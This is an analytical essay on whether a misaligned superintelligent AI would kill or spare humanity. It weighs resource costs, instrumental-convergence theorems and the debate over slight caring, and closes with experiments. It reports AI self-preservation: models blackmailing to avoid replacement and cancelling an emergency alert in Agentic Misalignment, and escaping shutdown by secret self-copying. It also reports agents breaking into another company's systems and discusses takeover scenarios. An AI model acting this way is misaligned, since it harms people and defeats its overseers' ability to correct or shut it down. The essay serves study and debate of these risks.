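Earth moves around the Sun, so a fixed hole would not be enough. If unsteered collectors orbit closer to the Sun than Earth does, the AI has to keep a whole ring clear. The ring's share of the sphere is Earth's radius divided by its distance from the Sun, about 4 × 10⁻⁵, or some 94,000 times as much as the hole. The AI could avoid this by steering collectors out of the way, or by turning each one edge-on as it passed between Earth and the Sun.

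Both figures also depend on treating the Sun as a point, when it is 109 times as wide as Earth. With collectors at Mercury's distance, a gap wide enough to give Earth normal daylight would cover about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere if it moved with Earth, and a fixed ring-shaped gap would cover about 0.7%. The AI would probably give up the least energy by collecting all the light and using mirrors to send Earth its usual share, which brings the loss back to roughly 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output.

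Heat is a harder problem. Collectors give off infrared radiation, so Earth could receive its normal sunlight and still overheat, as one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noticed. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated the effect for a swarm of solar panels. A complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140°C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. As a compromise, Peters found that a partial swarm at a little over twice Earth's distance from the Sun would warm Earth by less than 3°C but capture only 4% of the Sun's power.

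An AI limited to this design would have to give up 96% of the Sun's output to protect Earth's climate, far more than Yudkowsky's figure. It might have to give up much less if it shielded Earth from the infrared or pointed its radiators elsewhere. Even 4% of the Sun's output is about 800 billion times as much power as humanity uses now.

Keeping people alive takes much less energy than keeping the planet as it is. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth and 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. This figure covers only the energy that bodies use, and crops turn very little of the light they receive into food. Even if people needed a hundred times as much for farming, air and heating, the total would be 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output.

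These figures are all shares of a single star's output. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the AI would also have the rest of the reachable universe, which makes the true share smaller by a factor of about 10²⁰. The lost sunlight is then negligible in itself, and matters only if sparing humans slows the AI down at the start.

### What a delay costs

An AI that sends out its probes a year later will reach fewer galaxies, because the universe is expanding faster and faster and distant galaxies are continually passing out of reach.

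The limit is the event horizon, the greatest distance from which light leaving today could ever reach us. It is also the limit on how far anything leaving here today could ever get. *Mathematical Models in Isotropic Cosmology* (2016) gives a formula for this distance, which for a universe that expands forever is

D = c ∫ dt/a(t), from now to the infinite future.

Here c is the speed of light and a(t) is the size of the universe relative to today, so a is 1 now. Waiting a year removes the first year from the sum, which shortens D by one light-year. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the event horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, which is roughly 16 billion light-years away on standard figures for the expansion.

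The number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of the distance. The share lost by waiting a year is therefore three times 1 in 16 billion, or about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Slower probes would reach fewer galaxies, but a year's delay would lose the same share of them.

A second calculation gives nearly the same result. In the long run, distances in the universe will grow by a factor of about 2.7 roughly every 16 billion years, according to Page's *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?*. The reachable volume will then shrink by 3 parts in 16 billion each year, or 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

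The table converts these shares into galaxies, using Nesov's figure of 4 billion within reach.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.002 |
| One month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.06 |
| One year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.7 |
| Five and a half years | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 |

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt bases his figure of well under a billionth on a guess that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. The table supports his figure, since even a full year's delay comes to less than a fifth of a billionth.

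Christiano puts the gain from killing humans at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. At those figures, sparing humans would delay an AI by between five and a half years and two days. He expects the delay to be closer to a month than a year. On MIRI's view of how fast AI would advance, which he finds implausible, he thinks it would be only hours or days. So people who expect the fastest progress should also expect sparing humanity to delay an AI the least.

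The gain from burning the biosphere also looks small on this scale. Soares suggests that the extra energy could speed up the AI's expansion enough to reach galaxies it would otherwise miss. If burning the biosphere saved the full ten days, the AI would gain about 5 × 10⁻¹² of the reachable universe, or a fiftieth of one galaxy.

The cosmology in this calculation is solid, but the length of the delay is a guess, because it depends on how quickly the AI could move its industry off Earth and how much heat people could stand in the meantime. The guess would have to be far too low to change the conclusion, since even a 50-year delay would lose the AI less than a hundred-millionth of the resources it could otherwise reach.

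The small size of the loss is not reassuring if the AI is truly indifferent to humans. Even a month's delay loses about a sixteenth of a galaxy, or several billion stars, and an AI that cared only about stars would not give up one of them to save eight billion people.

### Earth, shelters or digital copies

The share of its resources an AI would need to keep humans alive also depends on what it preserves. Greenblatt considers three options. Preserving Earth would take the most, though he thinks it would still probably be less than a billionth of the AI's resources. The AI could use less by boiling the oceans and keeping people alive in shelters. It could also scan people's brains and run them as software, which would take perhaps a trillionth or less.

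An AI with only a slight wish to keep humans alive may therefore choose a kind of survival that people would hate. Suppose it is willing to give up one part in 100 billion of its resources for humanity, and that preserving Earth would take 50 times that much. It would not preserve the planet, but it could easily stay within its limit by scanning people and keeping digital copies. For anyone who doesn't believe that a digital copy of them would be them, this would mean death.

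The smallest estimates of the resources an AI would give up by leaving humans alive apply to a future with no forests, no oceans and perhaps no living human bodies. Estimates are therefore hard to compare unless they specify what survives.

### What the Arnault comparison proves

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is about Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. If Arnault has $170 billion, then $77.18 is the same fraction of his wealth as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's total output. He can easily afford to send you that much, but being rich doesn't mean he will.

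Yudkowsky was answering effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Some of them argue that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He stresses that the comparison with Arnault shows only that people don't give up even a tiny part of their wealth for something they have no interest in. It doesn't imply that Arnault never gives to good causes. Arnault could certainly spend $77 on an expensive cookie, he writes, but whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wanted to.

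It wouldn't help you if Arnault spent his money at random either. He could make about 2.2 billion payments of $77 before he ran out, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could spend $77 on.

The comparison is unfair in one respect. Arnault might turn you down because he can't give $77 to every person alive, which would come to over $600 billion, whereas the AI would have only one planet to deal with. But this difference matters only to somebody who would like to help and worries about having to help everyone else too. An AI with no interest in humans would refuse even if nobody else ever asked.

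Christiano draws a different lesson from numbers like these. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he points out that people willingly spend far more than that on things like protecting the environment and showing respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist. With so little at stake, he thinks even a very faint preference about humans would matter more than the resources gained by killing them. A faint wish to see humans dead would also outweigh the savings from leaving them alone.

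Yudkowsky and Christiano can both be right. An AI spares humans if it is willing to give up a larger share of its resources than sparing them requires. An indifferent AI is willing to give up nothing, so people die however small the required share is. If that share is 10⁻¹⁰, an AI willing to give up just a millionth of its resources for humans would give up 10,000 times as much as it needs to.

Yudkowsky accepts the last part in a way. If developers could make an AI care about humanity, he asks, why would they "need the Solar System to even be large?" The sunlight falling on Earth would be plenty. But he denies that anyone knows how to make an AI care. His disagreement with Christiano is therefore about w, which depends on whether the AI would care about humans or whether somebody would offer it something in exchange for sparing them, not on the size of the solar system.

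### When the cost is not tiny

The figures for delay are based on an AI that doesn't mind waiting. If an impatient AI cared 5% less about anything that came a year later, such as gaining a star, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it wanted by about 0.4%, nearly 300 million times the loss from cosmic expansion. A slight wish to keep humans alive would then no longer be enough for it to spare them.

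Greenblatt sees a problem if the AI loses much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. That is a discount rate of only about 0.001% a year, so an AI could be far more patient than any human investor and still be too impatient to spare people. He adds that impatience would make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from power that takes years to win and is more likely to accept an immediate deal with humans.

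Competition can make an AI lose more by protecting people, even if every AI is patient. Suppose two AI systems control equal industries that double in size every month. One pauses for a month to protect people and the other doesn't. The second is then twice as large, and the first's share of the total has fallen from half to a third. If they later divide the universe in proportion to their size, the first AI gets a third less than it would have without the pause, even though the pause barely reduces the total they divide.

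In a war, the slower side might lose everything. Christiano considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He thought an indifferent AI might also kill people incidentally, for their resources, but that this was less likely.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, there is one less major reason to think an AI would sacrifice much by leaving humans alive, so his prediction that everyone would die depends even more on the AI having no regard for people.

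Several AI systems could also agree to wait. If they all paused for the same month, none would fall behind, and the loss to each would return to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. An AI that cared slightly about people could compensate the others for waiting. The agreement would work only if at least one AI proposed it and the AIs could trust one another or enforce it. One commenter on Soares's post imagined AI systems agreeing on how to divide the universe and leaving humanity out of the negotiations.

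An AI could also have to give up a lot to leave humans alive if its goals are specific to Earth. Christiano mentions an AI that cares about turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre. The billions of other galaxies would be no substitute, so leaving Earth to humans would mean giving up most of what it wanted.

Greenblatt also worries about neglect. People and organisations are bad at pursuing very small aims unrelated to their main work, even when those aims take few resources, because somebody still has to find the time. He thinks AI systems running a huge industrial expansion might manage this better. But he considers it possible, though unlikely, that an AI would slightly prefer to keep humans alive and never act on that preference.

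## What the formal results about instrumental goals show

Soares's prediction that an indifferent AI would kill everyone assumes that the AI would take anything it could use, however much it already had. Years earlier, he had helped build a mathematical model of that assumption. The model is part of the research on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek the same few things. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed a version of this idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it into a general thesis in 2012.

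### A world divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, imagine a universe with a finite number of regions. At each step, an agent decides how to use its resources, such as energy or technology, and what to do in each region. Its actions in one region affect the others only by changing the resources it has available. The agent scores the final condition of each region. It knows exactly where every plan would lead and follows the one with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if it gives that region the same score whatever happens there.

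Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent could get more resources out of an ignored region than it put in, and could use the extra to do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. A plan that takes nothing from the region can't be optimal, because another plan takes resources from it and raises the total score for the other regions, while the ignored region's score stays the same. They admit that this will seem trivial to anyone who already found the informal argument obvious.

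For example, an agent might care only about filling a desert with computers. Each computer takes one unit of energy, and the desert supplies 100 units. People live on a nearby island. The agent could spend 5 units to cover the island with power stations and get 25 units back, but this would kill all the islanders. It can build 100 computers if it leaves the island alone and 100 − 5 + 25 = 120 if it builds the power stations, so it builds them.

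A bigger desert wouldn't save the islanders, because an agent with energy for a million computers would still prefer to have 1,000,020. The islanders would be safe if the power stations used more energy than they produced. If the desert had room for only 100 computers, the agent would be indifferent between stripping the island and sparing it.

The islanders might also have something to trade. If the agent could gain a net 30 units by trading with them, it would do better to trade than to take 20. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would cooperate in that case, but they expect that once an AI is much more powerful than humanity, it would gain more by force.

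### How much caring is enough

Now suppose the agent values the islanders' survival as much as v computers. Leaving them alone is worth 100 + v and stripping the island is worth 120, so the agent spares them if v is more than 20 and kills them if v is less. In general, if stripping the island gains the agent G elsewhere, it spares the islanders when v > G. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a closely related result: every optimal plan takes resources from a region if the gain from doing so is larger than the greatest difference the region's condition could make to the agent's score.

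Whether a larger universe helps the islanders depends on how the agent values them. Suppose the desert has enough energy for 200 billion computers and the island is unchanged. To spare the islanders, the agent must still value them at more than 20 computers, but that is now only a ten-billionth of what it could build. If it would give up a fixed share of its resources for them, even a tiny share is now enough. If it values their lives at five computers however many it has, they die just as before.

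An agent that cares enough about people to keep them alive may still make them worse off. If v is 30, the agent won't strip the island, but it could take a net 5 units and leave the islanders cold and poor, which it minds only as much as losing 3 computers. It would then score 100 + 5 + 27 = 132, compared with 130 for taking nothing. It would leave the island untouched only if it minded each possible loss to the islanders more than it valued what it would gain.

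An AI could also care about the wrong thing. In another of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's examples, each region is a row of ones and zeros, and the agent wants as many ones as possible, though ones in some regions count for more. It can destroy any digit to get energy and use that energy to change another. Suppose a one is worth 1 point in region A, 3 in region B and 2 in region C. A contains a single one, and B and C each contain a single zero. The agent does best by destroying C's zero and turning B's into a one, which scores 4 points, whereas destroying A's one instead would score only 3. So it destroys C's digit rather than A's, even though it gives C more weight, because C's digit isn't a one. People who lived in C and liked their zero would get no benefit from the extra weight.

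In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumption that an AI would give the human region little weight. He points out that the agent in this model gets its weights from outside, presumably from its designers, who could make the human region's weight large. The agent would then move resources into that region from elsewhere. He also finds it unsurprising that an indifferent agent would treat people badly, and gives the example of coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds up every morning.

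Both points are fair. The theorem takes the weights as given, so it can't show that an AI would be indifferent. But developers train their systems and can't set a weight directly, and the zero in region C shows that a large weight helps people only if the agent also wants what people want. Soares's prediction is still about the unsurprising case.

### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what an agent would do under most of the goals it might have, without assuming that it is indifferent to anything in particular. The agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, a setup called a Markov decision process. It follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

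They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit.

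Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, and its power is 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

The claim about "most" goals comes from counting the ways rewards can be assigned to outcomes. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in a library or in a workshop. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent does better by staying on in the other four. If there were 999 states besides "off", being switched off would get the highest reward in only one of every 1,000 assignments.

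Turner and colleagues prove more general versions of this for environments with the right symmetries. When one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as the smaller. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will therefore tend to avoid being switched off. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is best under most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring system.

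More power isn't always better for the agent, though. In one of the paper's examples, a route to a state with a power of 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while a route to a state with a power of 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3. The paper's main definition of power also assumes that the agent acts optimally, so anybody has the power to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. The paper also gives a definition for agents that don't know the best policy.

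These proofs aren't about people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that value the future almost as much as the present will tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking power would disempower others, and that they haven't proved that a superintelligence would seek power. An AI trying to avoid being switched off could do so without killing anyone, for example by copying itself to a computer its operators didn't know about or by making itself too useful to lose.

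### Whether useful means pursued

Thorstad mainly objects to inferring what an agent would do from what would be useful to it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To show that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity, one would have to show that they would want power enough to accept that result, not just that power would help them or that they would seek some of it.

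He revised his critique in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), where he also argues that shuffling rewards is a poor way to predict behaviour. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber. If blackmail and murder were added to the list, most ways of shuffling the values would make him a criminal of some kind, but the longer list doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

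One of his examples replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. By this reasoning, developers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. That sounds absurd, presumably because a sophisticated agent would notice that all these states are much alike. But then counting the states that each option leads to is a poor guide to whether the agent would mind being switched off.

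This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it. They noted that some shuffles may be more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward, but replied that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage dangerous power-seeking. In a later paper that Thorstad quotes, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals into an AI, so most rewards would produce an AI that seeks power. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond anything they have proved.

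In the 2026 version, Thorstad also argues against the informal claim that misaligned AI systems would seek power. He grants that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, since even one that slightly overvalued green tea would count as misaligned, but he thinks only a far worse fault would lead a system to disempower humanity. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

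That is decent evidence that a model can tell right from wrong in an obvious case, but weak evidence about what it would do when it has a task to finish. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, could presumably have explained why it is wrong to break into another company's computers.

### Agents with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow disputes an earlier step, the claim that most goals favour power. He works out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to choose, and finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but that he doesn't think this gives an AI a clear reason to disempower humans. Doing so might even close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

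A defender of instrumental convergence could reply that people are unpredictable, so an AI could leave less to chance by getting rid of them. But a bias toward leaving less to chance means only that such a choice is more likely to be the best one when nobody knows what the AI wants. The increase in likelihood may be small, and any desire the AI actually has about humans could easily outweigh it.

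Other philosophers question the ideas behind these arguments. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and their co-author deny that a rational agent must protect its goals. Someone who gives up wanting to be a pianist isn't irrational for no longer practising. The obvious reply is that an AI deciding today whether to let people change its goals still has the old ones, and can foresee that the change would make it less likely to achieve them. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of the two kinds philosophers have offered can support the thesis's frightening conclusions.

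In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) replies to both Gallow and Thorstad. He accepts that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is useful for most goals. He uses decision trees, which set out an agent's choices, the chance events that follow and the final outcomes. He gives the agent random preferences over those outcomes, with no outcome favoured in advance. His model covers more cases than the earlier ones because it needs neither separate regions nor a reward at every step, though it still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

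Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful whatever an agent wants, but that this idea often won't predict what the agent does. For example, an agent might have to choose between a door that offers tea or coffee and a door that offers wine or beer. Neither door gives it more power, so nobody can predict its choice without knowing its tastes. If a third door offers all four drinks, that door is at least as good as the others whatever the agent likes to drink. This is why Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

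That exception is worrying because it covers an AI able to take over the world. But seizing even complete control of the future rules out the outcome in which the agent left humans in charge. An agent that most wanted that outcome would do better not to seize power. Tarsney doesn't claim otherwise. He defends only one premise of the argument for catastrophe, and thinks it unclear whether aligning AI systems will be hard.

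### Power without killing

The agents in these models are all ideal reasoners whose goals are given at the start. Developers cannot use a theorem about what follows from a goal to find out which goals training has produced. An AI devoted to human welfare would also find power useful, because it could cure more diseases with more laboratories.

The theorems also don't imply that an AI would have to kill people to get power. It might kill people with a virus, or it might seize every army and power grid in an afternoon without hurting anyone, and its control could be just as complete either way. In the two-region example, the islanders die only because the power stations make the island uninhabitable. If the agent could instead use the same land for a kind of power station that gave back 26 units for the same 5 and didn't harm the islanders, it would choose that kind and they would live, even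 though it cared nothing for them.

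## Whether a misaligned AI would care about humans a little

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, the islanders die because the agent gives them no weight. The figures for sunlight and delay suggest that a patient AI with no serious rivals would spare people if it were willing to give up even a billionth of its resources for them. Such an AI would show slight caring, meaning that its goals would give a very small but real weight to human survival or welfare. Christiano thinks a misaligned AI might well care this much. Soares and Yudkowsky expect that it wouldn't, or that it would care about people in a way that did them no good.

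### How regard for people could get in

Christiano gave his fullest case in comments under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Soares argued there that AI systems won't share people's broad concern for other minds unless somebody works out how to give it to them. Christiano used "kindness" to mean the share of an agent's resources that it would devote to helping weaker agents get what they want. He was interested only in tiny amounts, enough for an AI to make a trivial effort for people but not a big sacrifice.

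Humans are the only very intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they care about others much more than a tiny amount. Christiano guessed that humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to the wishes of any weaker creatures that exist. He read Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. Such an AI would be at least a million times less kind than humans, and he thought it strange to be so confident of this.

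Someone might object that humans are singling out kindness because it is one of their own quirks, and that expecting it in AI systems is like expecting them to like art. Christiano answers that any species that built a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would be kind to it, so humans' reason for asking isn't that they happen to be kind themselves.

He also expects training to produce a jumble of preferences, which creates many chances for some regard for people to arise. That regard can be likely overall even if it is unlikely to come from any one influence. For example, if 1,000 independent influences shape what an AI wants, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving some regard for humans, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. These numbers are invented, and real influences would overlap, which would lower the figure.

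Several influences push today's AI systems towards kindness. The systems learn by imitating text written by people, many of whom are kind. Developers reward the systems for treating users well, and everyone who deals with them expects them to seem kind. Christiano also thinks an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that made it.

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a long list of accidents, such as people needing to trade favours, using empathy to predict one another and developing religions. He therefore doubts that an AI would be kind. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same list. He argues that humans might be unusually kind if kindness depended on a single accident, but if ten accidents each added a little, another kind of mind would probably have some helpful accidents of its own.

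Christiano thought one argument against his view was good. Evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were not very clever, and might have removed kindness if it had kept shaping us after we became smart, whereas developers do keep training AI systems as they become smarter. Christiano doubts that this would remove kindness unless kindness made an AI do worse in training, but he agrees that if kindness kept doing so for long enough, the AI would stop being kind.

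Humans are also not reliably kind, even if they are kind on average. Another participant in the debate pointed out that people have often shown no kindness to animals or to people outside their own group. An AI that learned from human writing could learn from these examples as well as from the kinder ones.

### Leaving people alone

Nesov suggested a version that requires less of the AI. It could respect the boundary around beings that already exist, rather than work out people's preferences and try to satisfy them. In the simplest form, it would set aside some energy and computing power for humans and their surroundings, and not interfere with what happens inside that boundary. Nesov thinks preferences are the wrong starting point because they encourage an AI to intervene wherever it sees a possible improvement, when people need a set of acceptable options and no manipulation.

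This would avoid some of the ways help can go wrong. As Nesov recognises, it wouldn't protect people from each other, since the danger from AI itself comes from inside human civilisation, not from outer space. The AI would also have a reason to interfere. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares writes that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that taking those people apart would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent it. Shulman replied that even several superintelligent guards for each person would need much less energy than keeping that person alive. If Shulman is right, an AI could stop people from building a rival and otherwise mostly leave them alone.

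### Caring in the right way

Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem" if the caring has to last as the AI becomes far more capable and reflects on its goals. In an interview, *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care only a very tiny amount to spare people. But he compares creating that small amount of care to programming a computer that nearly always runs an early operating system and very occasionally runs Windows 11, which would still require programmers to write all of Windows 11.

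This is a good answer to anyone who thinks developers could make their task easier by aiming for only a little caring. It is less convincing about caring that arises without anyone aiming for it. Windows 11 would never appear by accident, but evolution produced people who care about whales without anyone designing them to. The comparison with Windows 11 works only if regard for humans is as intricate as an operating system, which Christiano denies.

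In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they think caring about humans is so complicated. They distinguish an AI that gives a little weight to the full set of human values from one that has only some humanlike values. The first would use a small part of the universe to let people flourish. The second might be curious, want to conserve things and behave well 95% of the time, but still have no use for flourishing people once it could get exactly what it wanted.

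They also think an AI's other preferences would distort a small preference for preserving humans. Many people want to preserve nature, but given the power, they would remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. Soares told Christiano that he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could instead spend the $5 helping the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship.

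Caring about humanlike beings can give an AI a reason to replace living humans, and devoting more resources to such beings doesn't remove that reason. Suppose an AI values a living human at 1 and an improved imitation at 1.2, and each takes the same resources to maintain. It will then build imitations whether it devotes a billionth or a thousandth of its resources to humanlike beings. This is why Soares doesn't count an optimised facsimile of humanity as survival.

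Yudkowsky and Soares list several other ways caring could go wrong. An AI might grant any wish a person made, within some limit on energy, and humanity would end the first time someone wished for that. Or it might count all living things as "people" to nearly the same degree and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They use these examples to show how many kinds of caring there are, and expect that a real AI wouldn't care even in these flawed ways.

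In the earlier example of 1,000 influences, their objection is in effect that 1 in 1,000 is too high. If only one in a hundred ways of caring about humans would help them, each influence has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a helpful one, and the chance of getting at least one falls from 63% to 1%. The dispute is therefore mostly about what fraction of the ways of caring about humans would keep them alive.

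### Asking the people being helped

Christiano thinks this makes ordinary kindness sound much harder to get right than it is. If people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated the help, most people would try something else. Noticing that the creatures didn't want to die would be enough, even without a complete theory of what they would want after endless reflection.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues in *Being nicer than Clippy* that a key part of being nice is responding directly to what others want. If some aliens don't want to be killed, that is in itself a reason not to kill them. An AI with this attitude would not replace people with a facsimile, because the people would object. Carlsmith leaves aside whether AI systems would have this attitude.

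Soares replied that people's wishes aren't consistent enough to guide an AI safely. People might agree to each change in a long series and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. He compared this to letting teenagers permanently commit themselves to whatever philosophy they hold at the time. Christiano answered that the question was whether the result would be as bad as death, and that respect for people's autonomy would usually be enough to prevent that.

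Soares said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them in some direction it preferred. He also said Christiano's argument plausibly supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. He hadn't really tried to work out how confident he was in his own view, and wasn't sure he would go above 90%.

The argument about the narrow target is much stronger against a good future than against survival. Very few ways of caring would let people grow and flourish by their own standards for ever, but a good many might lead an AI not to kill people who ask it not to. Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples leave humans alive under bad rules, which is a reason to expect permanent disempowerment, possibly a miserable kind, but not extinction. The facsimile does involve everyone's death, so it is their best example for the claim in their book's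 title.

### Whether it would last

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, accepted that an AI of roughly human ability might care about existing people, but he expected it to stop caring once it became much smarter and rethought its ideas. He compared kindness to concern for the gods in the sky. People today do nothing for such gods because they have concluded that there are none, which might shock someone from an earlier age. An AI might similarly decide that "what humans want" was a confused idea. Habryka thought that he himself, after reflection, might see no reason to favour beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over better ones that could exist instead.

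Christiano didn't believe that people would give up 99% of their kindness towards existing creatures if they thought for longer. Greenblatt found this implausible too, because it seemed to imply that humans would choose, on reflection, to end humanity and use the resources for something else. He expected them to keep alive anyone who wanted to live.

Both views could be right, each about a different kind of caring. A stamp collector will trade a stamp for a better one, but a father won't trade his daughter for a cleverer child, however long he reflects on it. An AI's regard for humans would probably survive reflection if it were like the father's attachment, and might not if it were like the collector's taste. Nobody knows whether training would produce either kind of caring, or which one.

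Competition could also reduce how much AI systems care about people, since those that spent nothing on people would grow slightly faster. The direct effect is tiny. A group of AI systems that gave up a billionth of its resources for people every time its industry doubled would be only a ten-millionth behind after 100 doublings. The danger is early on, when protecting people may mean a real delay. Greenblatt pointed out that an AI that cared about people could compete as hard as any other at first and help them once it was secure, though this would work only if people were still alive by then.

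### A slight dislike

An AI could also have small preferences that people wouldn't want it to have. One participant asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth of its values devoted to protecting the weak wouldn't also have a trillionth devoted to watching its enemies suffer, or to exercising power over others. The participant thought a quick death might be better than living with the combined result of such preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that an AI that picked up preferences from every idea in its training text would care about Hell about as much as Heaven, unless something inclined it towards the ideas that people speak of fondly.

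Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want, and he included this possibility in his 50% estimate that a takeover would kill billions. He thought spite in particular was much less likely in AI systems than in humans, because he couldn't see what an AI would gain from it during training. The other participant suggested that spite could come from training AI systems to compete with one another, or from a failed attempt to teach them a sense of justice.

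An AI's preferences could harm people without involving spite. People spend some money on animal welfare but far more on meat, eggs and cheese, so a chicken should take little comfort in humans caring about it slightly. The comparison works only if the AI has some use for people, as farmers have for chickens, and Nesov doubts that it would.

### Tests that set a goal against a person

Experiments can show how existing systems behave when a goal conflicts with somebody's welfare, though they can't settle what a superintelligence would want. In one simulation from the best-known study, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model faced replacement and could threaten to reveal an affair to prevent it. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, according to Fortune (2025). The lowest rate was 79%,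 for DeepSeek-R1.

In another simulation, the executive who was about to shut the model down was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alert had gone out to the emergency services, and the model had a tool that could cancel it. Most of the models cancelled the alert. The programmer Simon Willison, who describes the test on his blog, calls it particularly contrived.

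Even taken at face value, the result isn't strong evidence that the model doesn't care slightly about people. The model could save the executive only by accepting its own shutdown, whereas Christiano's argument is about an AI that could save everyone by giving up a billionth of what it has. Many people who wouldn't die for a stranger would still give a stranger a dollar. To test whether an AI cares slightly, an experiment would have to let it spare people by giving up almost nothing, and none of these experiments does that.

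Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,440 lower-stakes scenarios for *ManagerBench* with the help of AI models. Each gives a model a business goal, such as raising a farm's yield, and two options. One achieves the goal but hurts people, for instance by causing minor injuries to farm workers. The other is safe but less effective. In 1,012 control scenarios, the harmful option damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

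| Model | Chose the safe option when people would be hurt | Chose the goal when only objects would be damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% |

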